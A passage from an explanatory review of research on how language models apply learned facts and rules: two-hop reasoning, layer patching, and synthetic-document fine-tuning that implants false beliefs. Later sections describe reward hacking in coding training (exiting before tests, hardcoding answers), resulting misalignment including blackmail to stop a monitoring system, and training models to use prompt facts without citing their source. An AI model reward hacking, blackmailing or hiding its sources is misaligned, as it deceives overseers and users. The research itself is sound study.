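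The added statements also made the test easier to pass without using the rule. They covered every pair in reverse, so the model learned directly that s9 is not smaller than s1 and could reverse that statement to answer whether s1 < s9. For the most distant pairs, it could use an even simpler strategy and accept every statement of the form "s1 < something" without comparing any symbols, because all such statements in training were true. This would also help explain why distant pairs were easier.

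New symbols remove the hints that familiar words carry, but the pattern of answers in training can introduce others. A better training set would include enough false statements to keep the model from always agreeing, but leave out the reverse of each test pair.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the published version, reports in its abstract that the models mostly did better than chance but did not reason consistently on every question. It suggests that the core reasoning happens during training rather than when the model answers. If so, a correct answer about s1 and s9 shows that training put the symbols in the right order, and the model may only be reading the answer from that order.

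### Rewriting a leaky question

Here is how an experimenter could remove the leaks from an application question about Aardvark in three steps.

| Version | Prompt | Replies that count | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Aardvark gives calling codes. Its reply to France is +33. How would it reply to Australia?" | Any reply containing the right code | The description and the example both supply the rule |
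| 1. Delete the description | "Aardvark's reply to France is +33. How would it reply to Australia?" | Any reply containing the right code | The example still supplies the rule |
| 2. Use another chatbot's example | "Barracuda's reply to 'How are you?' is 'Bien'. How would Aardvark reply to Australia?" | Any reply containing the right code | The reply can name the task first |
| 3. Count only direct answers | The same prompt, plus "Give only the reply" | "+61" alone | Only Aardvark's name |

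Barracuda is the French-speaking chatbot from the training demonstrations, so its example shows a short reply without revealing Aardvark's task. The example could still lead the model to answer in French, so the experimenter should try several examples and a version with none. With a current model, the third step also requires switching off hidden reasoning or discarding the replies that used it.

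If the prompt also omits Aardvark's name, leaving only "Give a reply to: Australia", a failure doesn't show whether the model can use what it learned. Nothing in the prompt indicates that Aardvark is relevant, so even a model that knows the rule perfectly might sensibly reply "Canberra".

An experimenter can check for this by putting "Aardvark replies to a country's name with its calling code" at the top of the same prompt. If the model still answers "Canberra", the prompt needs to give it a reason to reply as Aardvark.

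## New facts recalled but not combined

Aardvark's rule specifies a reply for every country, so an experimenter can test it on inputs the model has never seen. A single fact, such as "Anya was born on October 2, 1996", directly answers only one question. To test whether the model can apply the fact, the experimenter has to ask about something that follows from it, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. Answering usually requires a second fact, so the model can fail on either fact or on the step that combines them. The test also checks only a single answer, which the model might get right for some other reason.

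### Birth dates that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about some of the people and tested them on others, who appeared in the training data only in their biographies.

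Varied wording mattered as much here as it did for Pangolin. The models answered 9.7% of direct questions correctly when each person had one biography, and 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled.

Even these well-trained models struggled to use facts they could recite. A model could give a full birth date and still do badly when asked for the year alone. Guessing gives the right answer half the time on the question "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" After training on this question for 2,500 other people, a model got 60% right. It reached 76% with 10,000 people and 95% with 50,000, although there are only twelve months to sort into two groups. When the model wrote the month before answering, it reached 94% with 10,000 people.

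Comparisons were even harder. The researchers gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had the luckier major. With 50,000 people in the training set, the models scored 54%, barely above chance, but almost 100% when they wrote out the two majors before answering.

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, showed a similar weakness with real people. It gave the correct birth date for 99% of a set of celebrities, but when asked to compare two of those dates, it was right 71% of the time for people born from 1900 to 1950 and 52% for those born from 1900 to 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that its training data had fewer examples for 1900 to 1910. The comparison may also be harder for that group because the dates are closer together.

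### Two ways to combine new facts

Dai and colleagues took new facts from a biomedical database and an academic one, turned each into a question with an answer, and fine-tuned six open models on them. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues then tested the models on two kinds of application question.

| | Chaining | Intersection |
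|---|---|---|
| First training question | Which gene is expressed in the embryo? *IGFBP3* | Which protein carries the drug Acitretin? *ALB* |
| Second training question | Which drug targets IGFBP3? *Mecasermin* | Which protein carries the drug Propiolactone? *ALB* |
| Distractor | None | What is a side effect of Acitretin? *Tinnitus* |
| Test question | Which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo? *Mecasermin* | Which protein carries both drugs? *ALB* |

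In chaining, the test question doesn't name IGFBP3, so the model has to use the first fact to identify it before it can use the second. In intersection, the question names both drugs, and the answer is the protein they share.

The researchers checked that the facts were new by asking each model 1,000 of the training questions before fine-tuning. The models got 3.8% to 4.9% of the biomedical questions and 5.0% to 6.0% of the academic ones right, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Using new facts rules out most of the shortcuts that complicate two-step questions about known facts.

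The check could still miss some prior knowledge. Many genes are expressed in an embryo, so a model that already knew the fact might have named a different gene and been marked wrong. Davidson and colleagues found that models can confirm facts they can't produce, so adding yes/no questions would make the check stricter.

### An accuracy difference and a time lag

Dai and colleagues call the difference between recalling facts and using them the Knowing–Using Gap, and they measure it in two ways. Let *R*(*t*) be a model's accuracy on the training questions after *t* epochs (passes through the training texts), *U*(*t*) its accuracy on the application questions, and *E* the last epoch. The accuracy gap is:

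Δ*A* = *R*(*E*) − *U*(*E*)

The time lag depends on when the model starts to answer application questions reliably:

*t*ᵤ = the first *t* for which *U* = 1 at every epoch from *t* to *t* + *w*

Δ*T* = *t*ᵤ − *t*ᵣ

Here *t*ᵣ is the first epoch at which the model recalls the facts, and *w* sets how long it must keep answering the application question correctly. The researchers required ten correct epochs in a row.

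The lag was measured in small training runs of 30 epochs, each of which taught only the facts needed for one question. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-3B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

| Training and task | Recall begins | Reliable use begins | Lag in epochs | Final recall | Final use |
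|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, chaining | 10.9 | 16.9 | 6.0 | 100% | 32% |
| LoRA, intersection | 6.0 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 98% | 85% |
| Full, chaining | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 100% | 61% |
| Full, intersection | 2.2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 100% | 91% |

The lag is harder to interpret than the accuracy gap because it leaves out every run that never reached reliable use. With full fine-tuning, chaining has a much shorter lag than intersection, but it also has many more failures, and the slowest chaining questions may be among them. A model that first got its question right at epoch 25 would count as a failure, because training ended before it could stay right for ten epochs.

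The two starting points are also defined differently, since recall has to succeed only once but use has to succeed for ten epochs in a row. If both abilities appeared together but were unsteady at first, use would still seem to lag behind recall. Requiring ten epochs in a row of correct recall as well would make the comparison fairer.

For the main accuracy results, the researchers taught each model 1,000 facts at once, using LoRA for 50 epochs. Recall was 97% to nearly 100%, chaining accuracy was 5% to 18%, and intersection accuracy was 77% to 98%.

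Imperfect recall can't explain the chaining scores. If a model recalls each fact with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, it recalls both facts for a question 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% of the time. Even without independence, a model that fails to recall 10 of 1,000 facts is missing a needed fact for at most 10 of 500 chaining questions, if each fact belongs to one question. The conditional application rate is therefore almost the same as the chaining score.

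However, "recall" here means answering the same question the model was trained on. Berglund and colleagues showed that a model trained on a single repeated wording may transfer little to other wordings, and some facts in this experiment may be hard to retrieve in any other wording. When asked to write out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B still answered only 39% of chaining questions correctly, though a model that could recall both facts flexibly should do much better. Part of that shortfall may come from the scoring, which rejected any reply without the label "Answer:". Asking for reasoning also cut the same model's intersection score from 77% to 40%.

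Balesni and colleagues found cleaner evidence of a failure to combine facts, with chance-level results on questions that required two invented facts. Their four models, including GPT-4o, had practiced 30 wordings of every question and had seen worked two-step examples. The models did well on new two-step questions when they reasoned in writing, so they could retrieve both facts. Rigid recall may inflate the gap that Dai and colleagues measured, but models can fail to combine facts even when their recall is not rigid.

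### When the right answer is already a memorized one

The high intersection scores are weak evidence that the models combined facts. ALB is the memorized answer to both training questions, so a model can answer correctly by recalling the answer for Acitretin and ignoring Propiolactone. The distractor, tinnitus, does little to prevent this because the question asks about proteins.

A better test would be to teach the model two carriers for each drug, only one of which is shared. Some of the training questions already have several correct answers, and scoring those separately would be more informative than the average.

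Chaining has a milder version of the problem, since Mecasermin is the memorized answer to the second training question. In a small run, it may be the only drug the model has just learned, so the model could give it as the answer to any question about drugs. This may help explain why chaining accuracy was 30% to 61% in the small runs but at most 18% with 1,000 facts. Scoring was also more lenient in the small runs, where a reply only had to contain the answer.

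Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found the same problem in a standard test of changed facts. In 241 of 300 two-step questions, the final answer was the item that fine-tuning had just taught. Fine-tuned models got 81% to 89% of such questions right, but only about 30% of a separate set of 213 questions where the new fact supplied just the intermediate step. The mixed test hides this difference by giving a single score, which was 71% for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models.

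Some of the advantage of intersection over chaining could still be real. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* also asks for sums of two known numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The sum isn't the memorized answer to either part. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 89% of these questions correctly, compared with 60% of questions in which one fact leads to the next. Recalling two facts side by side seems easier than recalling them in sequence.

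### Copying an internal state from one layer to another

Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores a new fact in layers where the model's later reasoning doesn't use it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. This list is the token's internal state. The researchers tested their idea with self-patching, which works as follows for the question about genes expressed in the embryo:

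1. The model reads the question, and the researchers save its internal state for "embryo" at one layer, such as layer 27.
2. The model reads the same question again. At another layer, such as layer 18, the researchers replace the state for "embryo" with the saved one.
3. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers check whether the model answers "Mecasermin".
4. They repeat this for every pair of layers.

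Self-patching multiplied chaining accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2, depending on the model and the database. For Qwen2.5-3B on biomedical facts, accuracy rose from 11% to 54%. The saved state comes from the model itself, so the researchers conclude that the model already had the knowledge but didn't route it to the right layers.

But they counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and the successful pair could differ from question to question. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 possible pairs per question, and only someone who already knows the answer can tell which pair to trust. An earlier study of known facts, *Hopping Too Late* (2024), copied states from later layers to earlier ones and fixed 32% to 66% of failures, but it used the same generous way of counting.

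A control should show how often such a search succeeds by accident. Dai and colleagues inserted a state from an unrelated question, which helped much less.

| Chaining accuracy, biomedical facts | No patching | State from an unrelated question | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 15% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11% | 18% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 19% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 21% | 40% |

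However, the control search was smaller than the self-patching search. The researchers copied each unrelated state only into the layer it came from, which gave Qwen2.5-3B 36 attempts per question instead of 1,296. Those 36 attempts rescued about 8% of the questions that the model had otherwise failed. Matching the larger search would take 36 such rounds. If the rounds were independent, they would rescue 1 − 0.92³⁶, or 95%, which is more than self-patching achieved. The true figure is probably much lower, because attempts at neighboring layers are far from independent. Still, we can't determine from this control how much of the improvement came from the larger search.

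Another control varied the position of the patch instead. In small runs where Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts but never answered the chaining question, patching the state for the main entity ("embryo" in the example) recovered the answer in 64% of cases, compared with 14% for a random position and 5% for the marker at the start of the text. This is better evidence that the entity's state contains something useful, although the small runs also make a correct answer by chance more likely.

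The researchers also took the state for "embryo" from the training question instead of the chaining question. Mostly the same pairs of layers worked, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.80. The useful state therefore doesn't depend on the wording of the chaining question.

Even with a perfect control, a successful patch wouldn't prove that the model had the right knowledge in the wrong place. Copying a late state into an earlier layer also sends it through some layers twice, which gives the model extra computation. The extra computation can't fully explain the success, because copying early states forward into middle layers also worked, even though this skips layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, suggest that models fail multi-step questions because they recall the facts too weakly in the context of the longer question. If so, a patch might help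 by strengthening recall. But their main evidence against step-by-step processing comes from questions with three or four steps, and they didn't see the same pattern with two.

A method that never uses the answer gives a more realistic estimate. During fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the entity's state in a middle layer toward its state in a later layer. They chose one pair of layers in a pilot on Qwen2.5-3B and used the same relative depths for three other models. Chaining accuracy rose in every model, from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% in Llama 3.2 3B. The gain in Qwen2.5-3B was about a fifth of the gain from self-patching. Where a fact is stored seems to matter, but much less than the search over all pairs suggests.

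### Wrong place or wrong form

Balesni and colleagues directly tested whether the order of storage was the obstacle. They trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher layers, so that the model could look them up in sequence. It still did no better than chance. They also point out that if order were the only obstacle, facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50% even without this intervention.

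They suggest that the problem is the form in which a model learns a fact. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, but to say where Russ's spouse was born, it needs to use Hay to look up a birthplace.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this in a small model trained from scratch on invented symbols. The model learned to answer new two-step questions only when the second fact had served as the second step in other training examples. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. From single facts, its upper layers had learned little more than to output an already finished answer. Dai and colleagues taught all their facts singly, so if this account is right, chaining should be poor in their experiment too.

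Shi tested whether the form of the fact matters in larger models. For example, fine-tuning might teach a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, and the test would ask for the head of state of her country. Shi replaced the model's internal state for the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" with its state for "Japan" from a neutral sentence. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the state for her old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

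This control is stronger than the one for self-patching because the wrong countries went into the same place as the right one. But the patch supplies the intermediate answer, so it shows that the model can do the second step once it has Japan in a usable form, not that the model had worked out Japan by itself. Shi's measurements suggest that it often hadn't. At the layer where the second step finishes reading the phrase, the state was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions after fine-tuning, up from 23% before.

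Shi then trained models to represent the phrase the same way as the country's name. These models answered 62% to 71% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% when they used facts from their original training. Models trained with Dai and colleagues' penalty answered 11% to 25% of the same questions correctly, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. The settings differ, since Shi replaced facts that the models already knew and combined them with other known facts, while Dai and colleagues combined two new facts.

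### Newer models, and facts in the prompt

Newer and larger models also combine facts unreliably when they answer from memory. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, including recent ones from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. They asked two-step questions, such as when the director of *Jaws* was born, and kept a question only if the model could answer both parts separately. The resulting conditional application rate was 37% to 64% for these three model families. With four or more steps, it was 12% or less.

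The researchers also put the facts in the prompt, replacing the real names with invented ones and mixing in 16 irrelevant chains of facts. The same models then answered every two-step question correctly. They could combine two facts, so the shortfall came from using facts stored in memory. The models had learned those stored facts in their original training, so the results don't show how well they would combine facts learned through fine-tuning.

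Smaller models may fail even when the facts are in their input. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series that includes the study of invented biographies, models with 8 billion parameters read the birth years of three people and, for each of three other people, a statement that they were born in the same year as one of the first three. No model reliably beat the chance level of 33.3% when asked for the birth year of one of these other people.

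Dai and colleagues used models no larger than this, though trained differently. Putting both new facts in the prompt would show how many chaining questions each model can answer without having to recall them.

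## Invented facts taught through synthetic documents

Dai and colleagues taught models each new fact as a single question and answer, and the models then struggled with questions that needed two of those facts. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates the way real facts turn up in many different settings. An experimenter has one model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat a chosen claim as true, then fine-tunes another model on them.

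Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to teach invented facts to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). Such a claim works as a rule because it determines the right output for many requests, from recipes to oven settings. It also suits an experiment because a model that writes "450" for an ordinary cake is unlikely to have learned that number from real cookbooks.

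Here, "belief depth" means only the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. To measure it, the researchers checked whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity when processing the fact resembles its activity for true statements.

### Twenty-four facts and three ways to teach them

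The 24 facts fall into four classes, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model already learned.

| Class | Facts | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible but fails on inspection |
| Before cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a real event |
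| After cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | None, because the training data ends earlier |

The cake claim counts as egregious. It comes with a strange recipe that includes frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a subject. AlphaEdit works on short statements, so they had to split each invented story into single sentences. This mismatch may partly explain its poor results.

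For the third method, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A model then generated 40,000 documents from it, each about 500 tokens. They fine-tuned Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, teaching one fact at a time.

### From a cake temperature to a maintenance budget

Each test is further removed from the stated fact than the one before. The last column shows how the grading instructions treat an answer that doesn't show which temperature it is based on.

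| Question about cakes | What the model has to do | An answer with no sign of either temperature |
|---|---|---|
| What is the right baking temperature? | State the fact | Dropped as ambiguous |
| Write code for a smart oven | Choose a setting | Dropped as ambiguous |
| What safety rules does a commercial bakery need? | Notice that oven temperature matters | Counted as agreeing with the true fact |
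| What do bakeries spend on equipment maintenance? | Connect heat to wear, and wear to cost | Dropped as ambiguous |

A model can answer the direct question by completing a familiar string of words. The bakery safety question doesn't ask for a temperature, so the model has to recall the fact without being asked for it. The maintenance question adds further steps, such as inferring that hotter ovens might wear out sooner and cost more to keep running.

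In one of the study's comparisons, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the low end, the documents were just paraphrases of the original description. More variety made little difference to scores on direct questions but greatly improved scores on distant ones, so an experimenter who asked only direct questions would have judged the paraphrases about as good as the varied documents.

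Variety probably helps for more than one reason, though. A varied collection about baking cakes in hot ovens may well include an article on bakery safety, so the model could read the consequence instead of inferring it. The original descriptions also include possible implications of the invented fact. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem with Pangolin by checking that no training text showed the chatbot doing its task. The equivalent check for cakes would be to remove every document about safety, retrain the model and ask the safety question again.

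The prompts can also reveal part of the fact being tested. Another invented fact is that traders unconsciously favor prices that match Fibonacci ratios. In one task about it, the model has to improve a trading program, and the prompt includes the hint that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, which is a large part of the invented claim. Under the grading instructions, the judge must ignore anything the model could infer from the task, but the hint still makes the fact easier to recall.

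### Results by method and class

The table summarizes how strongly the models' answers agreed with the invented facts.

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks such as oven code | High, except for egregious facts | Low | High, except for egregious facts |
| Consequences and estimates | Model applies the fact | Low | Model applies the fact |
| Instructed to doubt what it was taught | Falls substantially | Low | Falls slightly, with some egregious facts weaker |
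| Four-turn debate with another model | Model often abandons the fact | Low | Model usually keeps the fact, except for some egregious ones |

Prompting did about as well as the documents on the distant questions, so those questions can't distinguish a model that has learned a fact from one that is following its instructions. The challenges did distinguish the two models. When the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked about the Kansas amendment, the document-trained model still answered that it had passed, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated it.

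More reasoning had little effect. The researchers taught six of the facts to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and allowed it up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one response, it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

Egregious facts needed more documents. One such invented fact was that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment. After training on 40,000 documents, the model agreed with this claim in 80% of its answers to direct questions. It agreed in 50% when the researchers instead repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

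Evidence from inside the model also depended on how plausible the facts were. The researchers taught 20 false and 20 true facts to a smaller Llama model and trained probes to pick out the false ones. The probes missed all five after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts, but caught most of the other false facts. The model may still believe a fact that the probes caught, because a probe can pick up on the unusual style of the synthetic documents, which used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does.

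### What happens to answers that take no side

An AI judge labels each answer as agreeing with the false fact, agreeing with the true fact, or ambiguous, and Slocum and colleagues leave the ambiguous answers out of the score. If *F* answers agree with the false fact, *T* with the true one and *A* with neither, there are two possible scores:

score with ambiguous answers dropped = *F* / (*F* + *T*)

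score with ambiguous answers kept = *F* / (*F* + *T* + *A*)

Suppose a model answers 40 questions about bakery costs. Eight answers assume 450°F, two assume 350°F, and 30 mention no temperature. Dropping the 30 gives a score of 80%, and keeping them gives 20%. Dropping them is reasonable for learning which temperature the model uses when it uses one, but misleading for learning how often the fact affects an answer.

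The tests also grade silent answers differently. The test of consequences would count those same 30 silent answers as agreement with the true fact, which would give a score of 20%. A model could therefore score higher on estimates than on consequences only because the estimate test drops its silent answers. Publishing the number of ambiguous answers alongside each score would fix this.

A model may clearly mention the fact without using it. The researchers give three estimates of the yearly tuition revenue from graduate programs that combine psychology and finance. The model that had learned the Fibonacci claim from documents cited it and arrived at $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but arrived at $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which never mentioned it. Under the grading instructions, the grader checks for specific false claims rather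 than a change in the final number, so the prompted answer could count as using the fact even if the fact didn't affect the estimate. A better test would compare many estimates from models with and without the fact.

The scores for after-cutoff facts require caution for a different reason: the untrained model already agreed with many of the false versions. The researchers chose surprising real events and invented versions in which the events didn't happen, which made the false versions more plausible. The scores also exclude refusals. The untrained model declined about half of the direct questions about these events, and the trained model declined 20%. If both models agreed with the false version in 80% of the answers they gave, their scores would be identical, but the untrained model would have given the false answer to about 40 of every 100 questions and the trained model to 64.

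### Facts that come up where they don't belong

Further training can shift a model's output in general. For example, the model may tend to bring up the new material even where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues trained on the synthetic documents alone in an early version of their method. A model trained this way on an invented story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, cited the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy.

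Mentioning an invented fact too often can inflate a model's score on questions only distantly related to that fact. If a model talks about 450°F ovens whenever a question involves food, it will also do so when asked about bakery safety, without having worked out that the temperature is relevant there.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding the ordinary web pages and putting a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Training rewarded the model for predicting the text after the tag, but not the tag itself. The model could therefore learn to bring up the fact mainly when the tag was present, and the test questions didn't include it. These changes had little effect on how strongly the model held the implanted facts, but the final models still mentioned them somewhat more often than the model did before this training.

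Over-mention can also be mistaken for self-knowledge. The researchers told models that the models had recently learned something false, and asked what it was. Some named the implanted fact, but they did so about as often when told they had learned something true. The fact was evidently prominent in the models, but their answers don't show that they recognized it as false.

### A law of gravity that the model uses and rejects

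Under the invented law of gravity, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to an eighth. Under the real law, it cuts the force to a quarter. After training, the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the false law and asked for a critique, it identified the law as false.

This model doesn't know the cubic law by Berglund and colleagues' strict definition, which requires a yes to every wording. It also doesn't know the real law by that definition if it denies that law while solving problems.

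But the critique is a leading question. In the researchers' printed prompt for the Kansas claim, the text is attributed to another model with false beliefs, and the model is asked what is false. This encourages the model to find fault with something, and even a faint memory of the real law would make the cubic one the obvious target. The researchers also found that models sometimes rejected an implanted claim more readily when the prompt attributed the text to another model than to the models themselves. An experimenter could test how much the wording matters by showing the gravity model a text with the correct law and the same instruction. If the model rejected that law too, its critique would be weak evidence of which law it knows.

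*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a related problem: when a model contradicts what it said in another setting, it may be lying or playing a role, or the new prompt may have changed what it treats as true. The paper argues that fine-tuned models raise much the same problem, and suggests changing the situation slightly to see how the model's actions change.

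Slocum and colleagues tested for role-play by telling the original model to pretend that an invented fact was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions, but much less often when also told to scrutinize its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it abandoned subtle and before-cutoff invented facts far more readily than the document-trained models did. So the document-trained models were probably not just pretending, at least for those two classes of facts.

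For gravity, which result matters depends on what we want to predict. As application questions, the physics problems indicate what the model would do if an engineer asked it to calculate an orbit. The critique indicates whether it would catch the error when reviewing someone else's work. Averaging the two results would hide the most useful finding, that the model uses the false law until someone asks it to look for a mistake.

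### A belief that didn't carry into later training

All of these tests measure what a model does immediately after learning a fact. A belief might also change what the model learns next. For example, the description of Pangolin helped a model discover the reward for answering in German.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a coding model might make its program exit before the tests run, or write the expected answers into it. Earlier work had found that models trained to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, for example by deceiving users. It had also found that including a prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent the broader misalignment.

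Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect with documents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helping developers find and fix flaws. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded hacking.

Before the reinforcement learning, the belief seemed well established. The model trained on the documents showed the belief more than the original model did on all of the researchers' measures, including tasks, indirect consequences and debates. It also judged examples of reward hacking from the coding problems more favorably, whether the prompt presented them as its own work or another model's.

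But the belief did not stop misalignment from spreading. Higher scores mean more misaligned behavior, and each training run's scores were averaged across ten measures. These averages ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for document-trained models that learned to hack, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents. With the reassuring prompt, models that learned to hack scored about the same as models that never did.

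Some of this difference existed before the reinforcement learning. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and the documents alone raised the score for that scenario from about 0 to 0.9. Because the overall score averages ten measures, this raised it by about 0.09. Leaving out that scenario gives a fairer comparison.

| Average over the other nine measures | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
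|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large for the model trained on the documents. Reinforcement learning on a version of the problems without the flaws raised that model only to 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to hack.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between reward hacking and bad behavior. To check that documents can affect later learning at all, they wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the morality of an act depends on its outcome. Models that read these and then learned to hack gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone.

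The inoculation documents may also have taught a different belief from the one the experiment needed. The published sample praises systems that find loopholes and tell people about them, and warns about systems that exploit loopholes silently. One of the test questions also describes an AI that reports a loophole to its developers. But the reinforcement learning rewarded the hack without requiring a report. A model could consistently approve of reported loopholes and still regard unreported hacks as bad, though its milder verdicts on the hacked code suggest that it at least partly approved of those too. Documents that described the exact hacks in the coding problems would separate this explanation from the one about old associations.

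Some of the other questions asked whether particular standards and company programs exist. A model can accept these invented details without accepting that reward hacking is good. The study also used only one model and one set of coding problems. It shows that a belief can pass many immediate tests and still fail to shape later learning as intended, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

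In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked whether one model could learn to treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many invented facts, with the relevant fact in a labeled space before each document. They then put new false facts in that space and asked the model about them.

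The fact is in the prompt here, so the test is whether the model treats it as something it already knew. An answer counts as belief only if the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in either the reply or the chain of thought.

On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model agreed with a fact, it almost always cited the fact's source. This makes the good scores for prompting in the earlier study less impressive, because a judge who checks only for agreement with the fact scores "bake it at 450°F" and "according to the instructions, bake it at 450°F" the same.

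The researchers also trained 25 models, each on documents about a single fact. The model with facts in its prompt came close to these models on questions about consequences and estimates, except for after-cutoff facts. It did worse than they did on practical tasks, where it often cited the prompt, and on questions that assumed the true fact.

When a user objected twice, the original model held on to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt raised the trained model's rate to 55%. That reward uses nearly the same standard as the belief score, so the model may have learned to hide its source without treating the fact as any more true. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this problem, and as a separate check they searched a readout of the model's internal activity for words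 such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model read a false fact in the prompt, and almost never in the trained models.

The method worked less well on Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the model acted on the supplied fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time. It mostly followed the prompt openly, which this test counts as a failure but which may be more desirable in ordinary use.

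Both kinds of training also made models more likely to treat things that don't exist as real. When asked about invented entities unrelated to the training, such as a mineral called orrenite, the original model gave an average probability of 0.8% that they were real. This rose to 11.6% in the model trained to use facts in its prompt and 34.3% in the models trained on documents about a single fact.

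## When training shifts every answer instead of teaching a rule

The models that came to treat orrenite as real had changed their answers to a question unrelated to their training. Such side effects can also raise the score on an application question, which makes it look as if the model is using the rule.

Suppose an experimenter trains a model on descriptions of an invented chatbot, Marmot, which gambles when the stake is small and plays safe when the stake is large. Afterwards, the model accepts more small gambles when it answers as Marmot. It may be following the rule, or training on text about gambling may have made it more likely to take risks, whatever the stake and whether or not it is answering as Marmot. Questions about small stakes can't separate these explanations, because both predict more gambling.

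In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned models with models that had received only a constant push, and found that a general shift of this sort explains several published results.

### A fixed direction in place of fine-tuning

LoRA, the cheaper form of fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues used, is short for low-rank adaptation. The weights it adds form two thin matrices. Let *h* be the internal state that enters one part of a layer, *W* the original weights there, and *A* and *B* the new matrices. The output is then:

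- original model: *Wh*
- with LoRA: *Wh* + *BAh*
- with a steering vector: *Wh* + *v*

*A* compresses *h* to a short list of numbers, and *B* expands that list back to full length. The length of the short list is the rank, which was 64 in the main experiments. LoRA's addition depends on *h*, so it can differ from one word to the next. A steering vector *v* is a fixed list of numbers, so its addition is the same regardless of the text.

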